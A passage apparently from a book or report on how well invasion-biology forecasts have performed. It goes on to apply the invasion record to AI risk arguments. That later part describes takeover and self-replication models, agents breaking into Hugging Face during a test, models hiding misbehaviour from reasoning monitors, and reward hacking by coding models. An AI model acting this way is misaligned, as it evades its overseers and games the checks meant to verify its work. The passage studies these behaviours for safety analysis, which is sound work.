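The economic studies had mostly considered ornamental plants, which are individually easy to replace. Biofuel crops are a harder case because growers want plants that grow fast, need little care and thrive on poor land, and many invasive plants have the same qualities. Giant reed, which some companies hoped to grow for fuel in the south-eastern United States, already lines the banks of the Rio Grande in Texas.

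In *Predicting Biofuel Invasiveness* (2015), Smith, Tekiela and Barney scored candidate biofuel plants with the WRA and with a newer American tool based on it. The American tool scores spread and harm separately and simulates how uncertainty in the answers affects the result. For comparison, they also scored 14 major crops, which they expected to be low risk, and 10 known invaders introduced for farming. The 40 species required 41 assessments because they scored the sterile and fertile forms of giant miscanthus, a biofuel grass, separately.

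| Group | Assessments | Rejected by the Australian tool | High risk on the American tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known invaders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Candidate biofuel plants | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Major crops | 14 | 9 | 5 |

Both tools identified every known invader but also flagged many crops. The five crops that both rated as high risk were rice, barley, canola, alfalfa and rye. Rye scored higher than kudzu on the American tool and about the same on the Australian one. Kudzu, a vine introduced as animal feed, has overrun large areas of the south-eastern United States.

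Smith and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that assessors score a whole species, even when its varieties behave very differently. Grain sorghum belongs to the same species as shattercane, a weed that drops its seeds easily and can persist in a field, so the assessors counted those traits against the crop. Scoring every variety separately would be impractical, because gardeners can buy more than 100 named varieties of ornamental miscanthus alone, and researchers have not studied most varieties closely.

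The second is that agronomists have studied crops thoroughly, including when they escape and become weeds, while ecologists have measured the effects of surprisingly few invaders. A well-studied crop can therefore score higher for harm than an invader whose effects nobody has studied. The tools also don't account for management, such as yearly harvesting, which can stop a crop from seeding and spreading.

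The paper is good evidence that a score cannot reliably rank crops against weeds. It is weaker evidence that the tools were wrong about whether crops can escape, because Smith and colleagues did not measure how often each crop had invaded. They expected low scores because farmers had domesticated these plants for centuries, but rye can be valuable to farmers and still grow as a weed. The sterile form of giant miscanthus also scored lower than the fertile one on both tools, so assessors can sometimes correct for differences within a species if they have the information.

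No country would have to ban rice because of these scores, since the questionnaire is for new arrivals, but a new crop as valuable as rice could be refused. Smith and colleagues criticised Keller's economic model for leaving out commercial crops, because wrongly refusing one could cost far more than refusing an ornamental shrub.

### The exchange in 2016

Researchers could settle part of this dispute with data. They could measure how often deliberate imports become invasive, compare the WRA with a two-question test on the same plants, and score crop varieties separately to see whether rye still ranks close to kudzu. They could also check whether customers buy something else when a plant is unavailable.

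Other disagreements are about values, such as how much farm income a government should give up to protect a native plant, or how heavily it should weigh damage that begins in 50 years. More data would not settle these questions. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness* (2006) concluded that the WRA's cut-offs suit a government that considers weeds very costly, so the cut-offs already reflect a value judgment. An importer who thinks that cost is lower could agree with every answer on the form and still object to a plant being rejected.

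In 2016, Doria Gordon, Flory and 24 co-authors replied to the biofuel study. They included Keller and Lodge, but also Hulme and Simberloff, who had doubted that ecologists would find general traits of invaders. The title of their paper, *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*, defends screening as one part of a larger system. Hulme had called screening's predictive value "questionable" four years earlier, so signing the reply was a clear move towards the defenders, though it still left room for the early detection he preferred.

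Barney, Smith and Tekiela replied the same year in *Weed Risk Assessments Can Be Useful, But Have Limitations*. They accepted that screening can be useful, as they had in 2015. Their main objection in 2015 had been to letting a score alone decide policy, especially for new crops. Some researchers had suggested using a weed assessment as the first stage, then running field trials on the plants that passed. Smith and colleagues calculated that the American tool would remove 77 per cent of the biofuel candidates at this stage, before anyone had tested them in the field or weighed their benefits.

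## Forecasts made in advance and checked later, 2013 to 2026

Both sides in the dispute over the WRA argued mainly from plants whose behaviour people already knew. Forecasts made in advance, with a date for checking them, are a stricter test, but they are rare in invasion biology. The best example is a horizon scan that ecologists carried out for Great Britain in 2013 and checked ten years later. In a horizon scan, experts rank species that are not yet present by how likely they are to arrive, establish and do harm.

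### How the British scan worked

Roy, Peyton and colleagues (2014), in *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, describe the procedure. Twenty-eight specialists worked in five groups, covering plants, vertebrates, marine species, freshwater invertebrates and land invertebrates. They proceeded as follows:

1. Over three months, the groups considered 591 species. They scored each from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) for arrival within ten years, establishment and impact on native wildlife.
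2. They multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 125, and dropped any species that scored below 3 on any of them. This left 245.
3. In April 2013 they met for two days in Oxfordshire, where they compared scores across groups, questioned one another and voted.
4. They agreed on a final list of 92 species.

The experts used the scores to guide their discussion but did not rank the species by score alone. Rough agar weed, a Pacific seaweed, scored 100, the same as every species in positions 2 to 10, yet they placed it between 21st and 30th. They had planned to rank every species individually but soon agreed that this was impossible. They put one species first, sorted the next 29 into bands, and left the other 62 as an unranked list of medium risks.

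The quagga mussel, a freshwater shellfish from the Black Sea region and a close relative of the zebra mussel, ranked first, scoring 5 on all three questions. It was already well established in the Netherlands, which has a climate like that of much of England and trades heavily with Britain, and it travels in ballast water and on pleasure boats. The experts expected it to make the water clearer by filtering it, which would help rooted plants but could also lead to toxic blooms of cyanobacteria. They also expected it to grow over native mussels. It was first recorded in Britain in 2014.

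### What had arrived by the end of 2022

Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, which appeared online in December 2025, made the first systematic check of such a scan. They searched databases and published reports for each of the 92 species. Sorting their results by the original ranking gives this table:

| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Arrived | Established | Eradicated |
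|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 92 | 31 | 9 | 3 |

Nine of the top ten species arrived, the exception being the round goby, a fish. Below the top ten, ranking made little difference to whether a species arrived. The arrival rate was 30 per cent in the second band, 40 per cent in the third and 24 per cent among the medium-risk species.

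The experts' arrival scores were informative but too high. Of the 46 species they scored 5, meaning "very likely", 22 arrived, compared with nine of the other 46. Most people would take "very likely" to mean much better than an even chance. However, some arrivals may have gone unnoticed.

An animal counted as an arrival if it got into the wild, even if it never bred there. Ten of the 31 arrivals were vertebrates, including the raccoon, the striped skunk and the snapping turtle, and none of the ten established a population. Raccoons had been escaping from British owners for years before the scan, so it was not hard to predict that another would escape within a decade. One arrival was a lionfish that was seen but not caught, so its exact species is unknown.

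Nineteen of the 31 had turned up in Britain before 2013 without becoming established. Peyton and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 92 species and estimated a 52 per cent chance of arrival for species with an earlier British record, compared with 23 per cent for those without one. An earlier record alone separated the species that arrived from those that did not about as well as the experts' arrival scores did. Species recorded in more of the nearby European countries were also more likely to arrive. Diet, habitat and the number of possible routes into Britain did not significantly predict arrival.

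Both predictors fit the idea of propagule pressure, since a species that lives nearby or has arrived before probably has more chances to arrive. But Peyton and colleagues point out that the reasoning may be partly circular. Experts know more about species close to Britain and are more likely to list them, and naturalists may watch more carefully for a species that has appeared before.

### From arrival to harm

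The experts chose species that they thought could arrive, establish and damage native wildlife, but far fewer had established than had arrived. Nine had established, and people had eradicated three others: the Asian longhorn beetle, American water-milfoil and the yellow-legged hornet. If those three count as species that would have established, the scan was right about establishment for 12 of 92 species, or 13 per cent. The top ten still did much better, with five of the ten.

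Nobody has checked the third part of the forecast. Peyton and colleagues measured success by arrivals, so they did not test whether the quagga mussel has changed British rivers as the experts expected. Ten years may also be too short to judge establishment, particularly for plants.

Another 112 introduced species that were not on the list arrived over the same period, so the list included 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22 per cent. This figure understates the scan's performance, because the experts deliberately left out species they considered harmless. In a quick review of the 112, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 might do harm and were uncertain about another 22. Counting only those 24 as misses gives 31 of 55 potentially harmful arrivals, or 56 per cent. Including the 22 uncertain species lowers the share to 40 per cent.

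These shares resemble a sensitivity, but they measure the arrival of species that might do harm, and the review relied on current knowledge. In 2013, information about a species' impact or route may not have existed, and the groups may have lacked a specialist on some kinds of animals.

The scan's specificity is unknown. To calculate it, researchers would have to trace the 499 species that the experts considered and left off the list. Even if all 112 unlisted arrivals came from those 499, only 22 per cent of the rejected species would have arrived, compared with 34 per cent of the listed ones. That comparison assumes that the count of 112 includes repeat arrivals, as the count of 31 does. It also doesn't measure harm, which was one of the main criteria for leaving a species out.

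Where possible, the specialists who had led the groups in 2013 also judged what had arrived. This kept the standards consistent, but forecasters were judging their own forecasts. Deciding whether a raccoon has been at large leaves little room for bias, but deciding whether a population sustains itself takes more judgement. For example, Peyton and colleagues did not count the American lobster as established, although a young one turned up in British waters in 2019.

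### Forecasts that change the outcome

The list was meant to influence events, which makes its accuracy harder to judge. The British government used it to plan for the yellow-legged hornet, which preys on honeybees and other insects. Members of the public report possible sightings, and teams destroy any nests they confirm. Between 2016 and 2023 there were 118 confirmed records, and the teams destroyed 109 nests.

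The experts had given the hornet a score of 5 for establishment. It had not established by the time of the check, but this is little evidence against the forecast because so many nests had been destroyed. A table of outcomes would show the same result if the hornet could never have survived in Britain.

Peyton and colleagues think that listed species are found sooner and dealt with more effectively, though they did not measure this. If they are right, listing a species raises its chance of being recorded as an arrival and lowers its chance of establishing. The scan would then seem better than it is at predicting arrivals and worse than it is at predicting establishment.

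People can easily miss a species they are not looking for. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015 but was first identified there in 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed. Unlisted arrivals are therefore probably undercounted, and the share of all arrivals that the scan had listed is probably overstated.

Other countries have produced similar lists, and Peyton and colleagues report at least four arrivals from the lists for Cyprus, two from Ireland's and two from Italy's. These arrivals are weak evidence of accuracy without systematic checks of the whole lists. The European Union's scan, described in *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, narrowed 329 species to 66. It also covered a ten-year period, which has not yet ended.

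The method is cheap for governments, which pay mainly for travel and meals, but the experts' unpaid time can be worth far more. One estimate valued that time at almost £1 million for a scan of 13 British overseas territories. The British results support using such lists to decide which species to watch for, but they are much weaker evidence that experts can predict which arrivals will do damage.

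### Earlier warnings about zebra mussels

Before the quagga mussel, biologists had correctly predicted the arrival of the zebra mussel in North America's Great Lakes, and one of the warnings was based on direct evidence. In 1980 the Canadian government hired consultants to study ballast water. According to Ricciardi and Rasmussen's *Predicting the identity and impact of future biological invaders*, the consultants reported in 1981 that ships from Europe were carrying living mussel larvae to the lakes, and predicted that the zebra mussel would establish in North America.

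People discovered zebra mussels in Lake St. Clair in June 1988. *Distribution and dispersal of the zebra mussel (Dreissena polymorpha)* (1991) estimates from their sizes that they arrived in late 1986, probably in ballast water. Consultants had named the right species, route and destination about five years before the mussels arrived.

Ricciardi and Rasmussen suspect that officials ignored the report because so many people believed invasions were unpredictable. The US Congress passed a law on aquatic invaders in 1990, after the mussels had spread. *Zebra Mussel*, an account of the invasion's effect on federal policy, explains that the law directs the Coast Guard to make sure ships bound for the lakes replace fresh ballast water with salt water.

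In 1993, Edward Mills and colleagues predicted that a New Zealand snail, *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, would invade the Great Lakes, because it had already spread widely in Europe. By 1997 biologists had reported it in Lake Ontario. Ricciardi and Rasmussen extended this reasoning to animals from the region around the Black and Caspian seas. They named 17 as probable future arrivals because these could survive in ballast water, tolerated a wide range of salinity and had recently invaded somewhere else.

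These North American forecasts had no deadlines, so if the zebra mussel had still been absent in 2000, that would not have proved the consultants wrong. The British scan was easier to check because it covered a fixed ten-year period and its full list was published, including the species that never came. Like Froggatt's warning about cane toads, the successful warnings about mussels and snails do not show how often such warnings are right.

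### Pines in New Zealand and vines in Florida

Two other tests compared risk scores with how introduced plants had behaved. Neither was strictly a forecast, because the plants had already arrived, but both addressed questions that the British check had not answered.

Wyse and Hulme asked whether anyone could have predicted how fast ten established pine species would spread across New Zealand. They compared ten measures of risk, including WRA scores, experts' ratings, planting scale, tree height and how fast the seeds fall. Some of the measures came from computer models of how far seeds travel. In the simplest such model, the distance is the wind speed times the height the seed falls from, divided by its falling speed. A seed that falls 20 metres at 1 metre per second in a wind of 5 metres per second lands 100 metres away.

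Only the dispersal models significantly predicted the pines' rates of spread, and the best predictor was modelled long-distance dispersal from forests. Experts' ratings correlated with how fast the seeds fall, which suggests the experts were judging something relevant, but neither their ratings nor falling speed alone significantly predicted spread. Wyse and Hulme warn that experts are likely to underestimate how fast supposedly low-risk pines will spread.

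With only ten species, a simple correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so a moderately useful score could easily have failed. The result is therefore better evidence for the dispersal models than against everything else tested. The WRA's poor result also makes sense, because its designers built it for deciding whether a plant should enter a country, not for predicting how fast it would spread.

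The Florida test was about which plants had become invasive. Gordon, Lieurance and Flory, in *Predicted versus actual invasiveness of climbing vines in Florida*, compared WRA results with the present status of 84 introduced vines. The system could not decide on 17 per cent of them. Its results for the other 70 were as follows, with the correct predictions worked out from the reported percentages:

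| | Invasive in Florida | Not invasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated high risk** | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| **Rated low risk** | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| **Total** | 38 | 32 | 70 |

The WRA flagged 89 per cent of the invasive vines as high-risk, close to its results elsewhere, but cleared only 53 per cent of the non-invasive ones. About 69 per cent of the vines it flagged were invasive, a modest improvement on the base rate of 54 per cent. If 5.4 per cent of proposed imports were invaders, as in the economic studies, only about one in ten flagged species would be invasive at the same error rates.

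Some of the 15 species counted as false alarms may still become invasive. *Predicted versus actual invasiveness of vines in Florida's natural areas* (2015), an earlier report on the project by the same researchers, found that over 50 per cent of the vines that had been in Florida for more than 50 years were invasive, compared with 35 per cent of more recent arrivals. Gordon and colleagues left open whether the 15 species need more time to become invasive or the WRA flags too many vines. Checking the same species again in a few decades would help to settle this.

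### Machine-learning models

Ecologists have recently turned to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in many past cases and uses them to classify new ones. One of the highest reported accuracies comes from Julissa Rojas-Sandoval, an ecologist at the University of Connecticut, and two colleagues, who adapted methods that astronomers use to sort galaxies. According to The Applied Ecologist's *Using machine learning to predict invasion success* (2026), they trained models on more than 1,000 plant species introduced to 15 Caribbean islands and predicted invasion success with over 90 per cent accuracy.

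The models used information on the plants' biology, the habitats they prefer, and where they had already invaded. Plants were more likely to invade if they thrive in disturbed places or in many different environments, or if they had invaded elsewhere. UConn Today's *A New AI-Based Method to Help Prevent Biological Invasions* adds that the same was true of plants that can reproduce in several ways, such as from both seeds and cuttings. These results largely agree with what ecologists had found by older methods. The models also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, which a WRA score does not.

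The researchers measured this accuracy on past introductions. Nobody has yet published a list of plants that the models predict will invade the Caribbean and checked it against later invasions. Rojas-Sandoval plans to try the models in other regions and says that each region may need its own model.

As with the WRA, overall accuracy means little without the base rate. If only a tenth of the plants were invasive, a model that classified every plant as harmless would also be 90 per cent accurate. The invasion histories may also include invasions that happened after the plants reached the Caribbean.

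A 2023 study by Javier Galán Díaz and colleagues tried, with less success, to predict invasion from plants' characteristics in their native range. Botany One's *Can you predict a successful invasive species before it invades* reports that accuracy fell to just under 59 per cent when the model included the stages of invasion. Some decline is expected, since a model that must choose among several stages has more ways to be wrong, but officials need to know whether a plant will only survive or also spread.

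Forecasts of animal invasions have similar limits. *Objective risk assessment of bark and ambrosia beetles non‐indigenous to North America* uses earlier introductions to predict the impact of beetles that have not yet reached the United States, and tests the method on subsets of known cases. The method assumes that past arrivals are representative of future ones, and new trade routes could make that assumption wrong. In *Forecasting alien species establishment and source regions*, Zurápiti, Kass and colleagues (2025) predict which introduced ants could establish in Japan, based mainly on climate, but their forecast is too recent to check.

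*Field validation of multiple species distribution models shows variation in performance* describes a stronger kind of test. The researchers used several methods, including machine learning, to map where the tiger mosquito should live at the edge of its expanding range, then looked for mosquitoes where the maps disagreed. The models' accuracy varied by method, and also differed between this field check and the usual statistical tests on existing data. But the test was of where a known invader lives, which is easier to predict than which new species will invade.

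### Species with no record elsewhere

The British scan, the Caribbean models and the forecast of the New Zealand snail all relied partly on species' histories in other places. Peyton and colleagues doubt that any horizon scan can identify every invader, partly because about a quarter of newly recorded introduced species have no such history.

*Trouble on the horizon*, a review of ways to anticipate invasions, notes that most lists of potential arrivals start from databases of species already known to be invasive elsewhere. It argues that these exercises should not be called "horizon scanning". The British experts started from a wider range of sources, but they listed only species with good evidence of harm to wildlife. For example, they thought that parasitic wasps and other insect parasitoids could have far-reaching effects, but they named none because there was too little evidence.

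Roy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had anticipated the yellow-legged hornet's arrival in France either. It came from Asia, probably by accident with horticultural goods. After its discovery in France in 2004 it spread north and east, and by 2013 the British experts could see from its behaviour there that it was likely to cross the Channel.

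## How the invasion record is used in arguments about AI

British experts could judge the yellow-legged hornet by its record in France, but AI systems far more capable than humans have no record anywhere yet. People who argue about the effects of such systems therefore often rely on comparisons, including those with introduced species. Some use these comparisons to warn and others to reassure. A sceptic could doubt both the warnings and the reassurances because ecological forecasts have a mixed record.

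### Introduced species as a warning

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues against building highly capable AI agents that pursue goals on their own, compares AI to an invasive species that competes with native species for the same niche. If the invader's advantages are large enough, the natives end up in a diminished role or die out. The paper makes this comparison in reply to the hope that humans and AI could reach a mutually beneficial arrangement, as many species have. Even predators depend on their prey, but the paper considers them a less apt comparison because predators and prey occupy different niches, whereas developers are designing AI to do things that people do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had already compared AI to an invasive species, adding that AI systems could adapt much faster than humans because they lack our biological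 limits.

Invasions can begin with very few individuals. Australia's cane toads started with about a hundred animals and Lake Victoria's Nile perch with perhaps a few hundred. Neither species had to be hostile to do harm, and nobody has managed to remove either. An AI system could multiply faster because it can copy itself as often as available computing power allows.

The "second species" argument is more general and compares AI with humans rather than toads. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) sets it out roughly as follows:

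1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" surpassed them in those abilities, people would no longer decide what happens next, and most of what could have made the future good would be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this reasoning "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition. AI Impacts lists several objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. A calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Humans may also owe their position less to individual ability than to culture, which lets them store and share knowledge. This last objection is not very reassuring, since AI systems can share knowledge too.

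The invasion record gives the first step little support, because few invaders succeed through intelligence. It better supports the broader claim that a newcomer can devastate residents through any large advantage the residents have never faced, such as the cane toad's poison. But the toad and the perch are famous failures, so they show that such a takeover can happen, but not how often.

### Introduced species as reassurance

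The reassuring argument is based on the whole record instead of its worst cases. Many introduced species never establish populations, and IPBES found evidence of harm for a little under a tenth of those that do. The argument is that, by analogy, a new kind of AI system would probably not spread, or would do little damage if it did.

A wider version of the argument considers relationships between species in general. Some species benefit each other. Humans could probably wipe out honeybees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. Others mostly avoid conflict, as swimmers do with jellyfish, since moving away is easier than killing every jellyfish in the sea. Most ignore each other. People who argue this way accept that greater ability would make it easier for an AI system to eliminate humans, but they say it would also make it easier to avoid humans or cooperate with them, so ability alone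 does not determine what the system would do.

That reply is good, but the count of peaceful relationships is less convincing. It includes many pairs of species that rarely meet or compete, and it omits pairs in which one species has already eliminated the other. A survey of Tahiti's forests today would find few conflicts between wolfsnails and native tree snails because most of the tree snails are gone. Indifference can also be deadly, as when people clear a forest for farmland and kill the insects living there.

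In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to quantify comparisons like these using reference classes, which are sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. One class covers the arrival of a species much more capable than those already present. Its evidence includes the large animals that disappeared after humans arrived and the island birds lost to invasive mammals. Estimates of the share of existing species that such a newcomer drives to extinction ranged from zero to 67 per cent. Their weighted average was 6.7 per cent using the ordinary mean, about 13 times the 0.5 per cent obtained using the geometric mean, which gives less influence to high values.

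Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep citing cases that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows what a high or low estimate depends on. In this analysis, forecasters who give more weight to humans' effect on other animals should be more worried about AI. This is a fair defence of what Freitas-Groff calls a rough exercise, but it does not establish how much weight that effect should get.

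### Poor forecasts as a reason to doubt both

The sceptical argument has no prominent author, but it is easy to construct. Ecologists have studied invasions for decades and know a lot about the organisms, yet they still often fail to predict which species will do harm. A society that adopts advanced AI is also a complex adaptive system, and forecasters have much less experience of it. On this view, neither the alarming nor the reassuring forecasts deserve much trust.

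*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* comes close to using the invasion record but does not. It considers three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or trusting the judgement of someone with a good record. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should occur. The essay concludes that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. It rejects animal extinctions as a reference class because they provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

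Track records are also a poor guide to forecasts of rare events. In the essay's example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts. The British horizon scan, by comparison, covered 92 species and took ten years to check.

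Most of the skepticism in the essay is about alarm over AI. It suggests, for example, that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. But if nobody can estimate a risk reliably, that skepticism should also apply to claims that the risk is small.

Ecologists have also forecast better than the sceptical argument implies. They have predicted fairly well which plants an insect can live on and which climates will suit a species. Nine of the ten species at the top of the British list arrived. Forecasts did worse when they depended on a long chain of effects, as with the opossum shrimp. Doubt should therefore be stronger about what AI will do to society over decades than about narrow questions, such as whether a particular model can do a particular task.

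Even well-founded doubt does not justify waiting. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, agree that nobody can reliably predict the abilities of AI systems or the harm they will do. They conclude that governments should be able to act early, because by the time the effects are clear it may be too late. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how far the disease has spread. They also want rules that change as evidence comes in, much as Hulme wanted weed managers to adjust their plans. Governments that act early will sometimes respond to false alarms, so whether early action is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as with plant imports.

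### What ecological models add

Other researchers use ecology's equations instead of its case histories. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems and proposed using such indicators to assess the risk from AI applications. Two other models published in 2026 calculate when a population of AI systems would grow and when humans could coexist with it.

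In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each period the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members, for example because people shut them down. The agents also make a joint attempt to gain more computing power, which succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, they add *κ* new agents for each existing one. The population grows if *p* is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

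If the agents share what they discover, a larger group should succeed more often. Suppose that a developer tests *N*₀ agents and finds that they succeed with probability *p*₀. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a group of *N* agents then succeeds with probability

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^−*β*

where *β* measures how much collaboration helps. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ* gives the critical population, above which the agents multiply:

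critical population = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent, and *β* is 0.035. The critical population is then about 463. The developer would see 16 agents fail to sustain themselves, although 500 of the same agents could multiply. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and it can also make small releases of animals fail where larger ones would succeed.

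The result is very sensitive to *β*. Doubling it lowers the critical population to about 86, and halving it raises the critical population to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing group of agents is near its threshold. They assume that the supply of computers never runs short and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, both of which favour growth. But their warning about small tests does not depend on the exact figure. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in a controlled setting and measure how the agents' abilities change.

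*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines the hope that humans and AI will benefit each other. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat humans kindly because the machines would depend on them. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI system can either replicate less in order to help humans or put everything into replicating. Helping can benefit a system because systems that share software may all fail at once, and people may prefer to restore those that have been useful. This advantage disappears if people cannot tell which systems helped them, or if the systems can recover well enough without human help.

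AI may help humans somewhat but not enough for them to survive. Humans can survive in the long run only if more than half of all AI activity is helpful, assuming that AI's influence on them keeps growing without limit and that a unit of self-serving activity does as much harm as a unit of helpful activity does good.

Chance also affected the outcome when Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures struck the AI population. Humans reached lasting growth in 52 per cent of them, a figure that depends on the values chosen for the simulation and is not an estimate for the real world. In one run, five early failures slowed the AI population long enough for humans to grow and gain more influence over it. In another, with only one early failure, humans declined towards zero. When the AI systems depended entirely on people to restore them, they could not drive humans to extinction,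 because harming humans weakened their own ability to recover. The model therefore supports Butler's hope only under certain conditions, which would be undermined if AI systems became more independent of humans.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The largest difference is that ecologists can count tens of thousands of established introduced species and check which have done harm, while there is no comparable list of highly advanced AI systems and their outcomes. Developers have released many models without a catastrophe, but these were less capable than the systems people worry about most, so their record is a poor guide to the danger from those systems. Past releases can be a poor guide even for a single species. The harlequin ladybird became established after almost seventy years of failed releases.

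Developers have better tools than ecologists in other respects. They can test a model thousands of times, examine its internal workings and retrain it if they find a fault. An ecologist who finds that a weevil also eats non-target thistles can only decide not to release it.

No-choice tests, which offer an insect a single kind of plant, tend to exaggerate the risk. Tests of AI can make the more dangerous error of understating it, because a system with harmful goals might behave well until it could act on them safely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites several settings in which researchers have already observed AI systems deceiving people to achieve a goal. Retraining can also backfire. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strongly penalising models when their written reasoning showed misbehaviour led them to hide the misbehaviour rather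 than stop.

A developer can recall an AI model by shutting it down on its own computers, which is far easier than eradicating cane toads from Queensland. Recall becomes much harder once copies are running on computers the developer does not control. During a test at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In ecologists' terms, this was closer to an escape from captivity than to establishment, because the agents did not found a self-sustaining population.

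The warning also relies on two meanings of "niche". An invader usually takes food or space that native species need to survive. An AI system that takes over an accountant's work does not take the accountant's food, and the accountant may even share in the gains. The comparison holds only if AI competes with humans for something they need, such as energy, land or control over their own institutions. Developers also choose which models to train and sell, which is more like breeding crops than releasing toads, though commercial and military competition could still push them to choose more independent systems.

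In another respect, the invasion record may understate the danger from AI, because toads cannot find out about the barrier planned for Western Australia and prepare for it. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that chimpanzees never managed to switch off humanity because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system could do the same to us.

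### Why missing individual invaders does not refute the warning

A forecaster can be bad at picking out which species will become invasive and still be right that some will. Suppose people introduce 100 species, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of doing great harm, and nothing distinguishes the dangerous ones. An expert who calls every species harmless will be right in 95 cases on average. Yet the chance that at least one does great harm is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent.

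Experts' difficulty in predicting which introduced species will become invasive is not evidence that introductions are safe. Likewise, if developers could not tell which of their systems were dangerous, that would not mean that all of them were safe.

But the calculation depends on the 5 per cent figure, and nobody has a comparable figure for advanced AI. If each system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of harm from 100 of them would be about 0.01 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Kolt and colleagues point out that many AI products are built on the same underlying models, so their failures may be connected. In the extreme case, if all 100 systems shared a single flaw with a 5 per cent chance of proving disastrous, the chance of any disaster would be 5 per cent instead of 99.4 per cent, but all 100 systems would fail together if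 it happened.

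## How forecasts about trained AI systems have turned out

Nobody has a base rate for disasters caused by advanced AI, but people have made narrower forecasts about how AI systems would behave and how fast they would improve, and the outcomes of some are now known. Most of these forecasts are harder to grade than the British horizon scan of introduced species, because the forecasters set no deadline or did not say what would prove the forecast wrong.

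### A warning about reward hacking

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high score, called the reward, more likely. The designers decide what earns the reward, and they can get this wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, so it could get a perfect score by closing its eyes. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

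In 2016, programs that played video games were already exploiting glitches. The forecast was that such reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". One reason was that a more complicated system can have more exploitable flaws, just as a longer computer program has more bugs. Another was that a measure can stop tracking success once a system optimizes heavily for it. For example, an office may usually be cleaner when a robot uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

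Amodei and colleagues gave no rate or date, did not define "common", and set no point at which their forecast could be judged wrong. It would have failed if reward hacking had become rarer as systems grew more complex, for example because developers had learned to write better rewards. But a few new examples each year would have seemed to confirm it.

The problem now appears in AI models that write software, which are often rewarded in training for code that passes a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine such models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. Gui had removed the real solutions beforehand, but nearly all the models searched for them at least once instead of working out the answer. They did this mostly on the hardest tasks, and none did it on two of the easier ones. Claude Opus 4.8's only recorded search was on a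 task where looking around the system was part of the job.

Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments where they could find the answer. Some of the searches may have been innocent, since engineers also look through a system for useful files. The tasks were chosen because they were hard, so the results show what models do when they are stuck, which may happen much less often in everyday work.

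*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited flaws in another set of tasks. The rates ranged from zero to 13.9 per cent. The highest was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes tried to change the constraints of a task in order to succeed, especially on harder versions. Several other models had low rates:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
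| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

Among these five, the models that solved the most tasks cheated least. This is evidence against a simple reading of the 2016 forecast, that each more capable generation cheats more. Developers can apparently reduce cheating. Gui also cites audits which found that models took fewer shortcuts when their instructions named the sources that were off limits.

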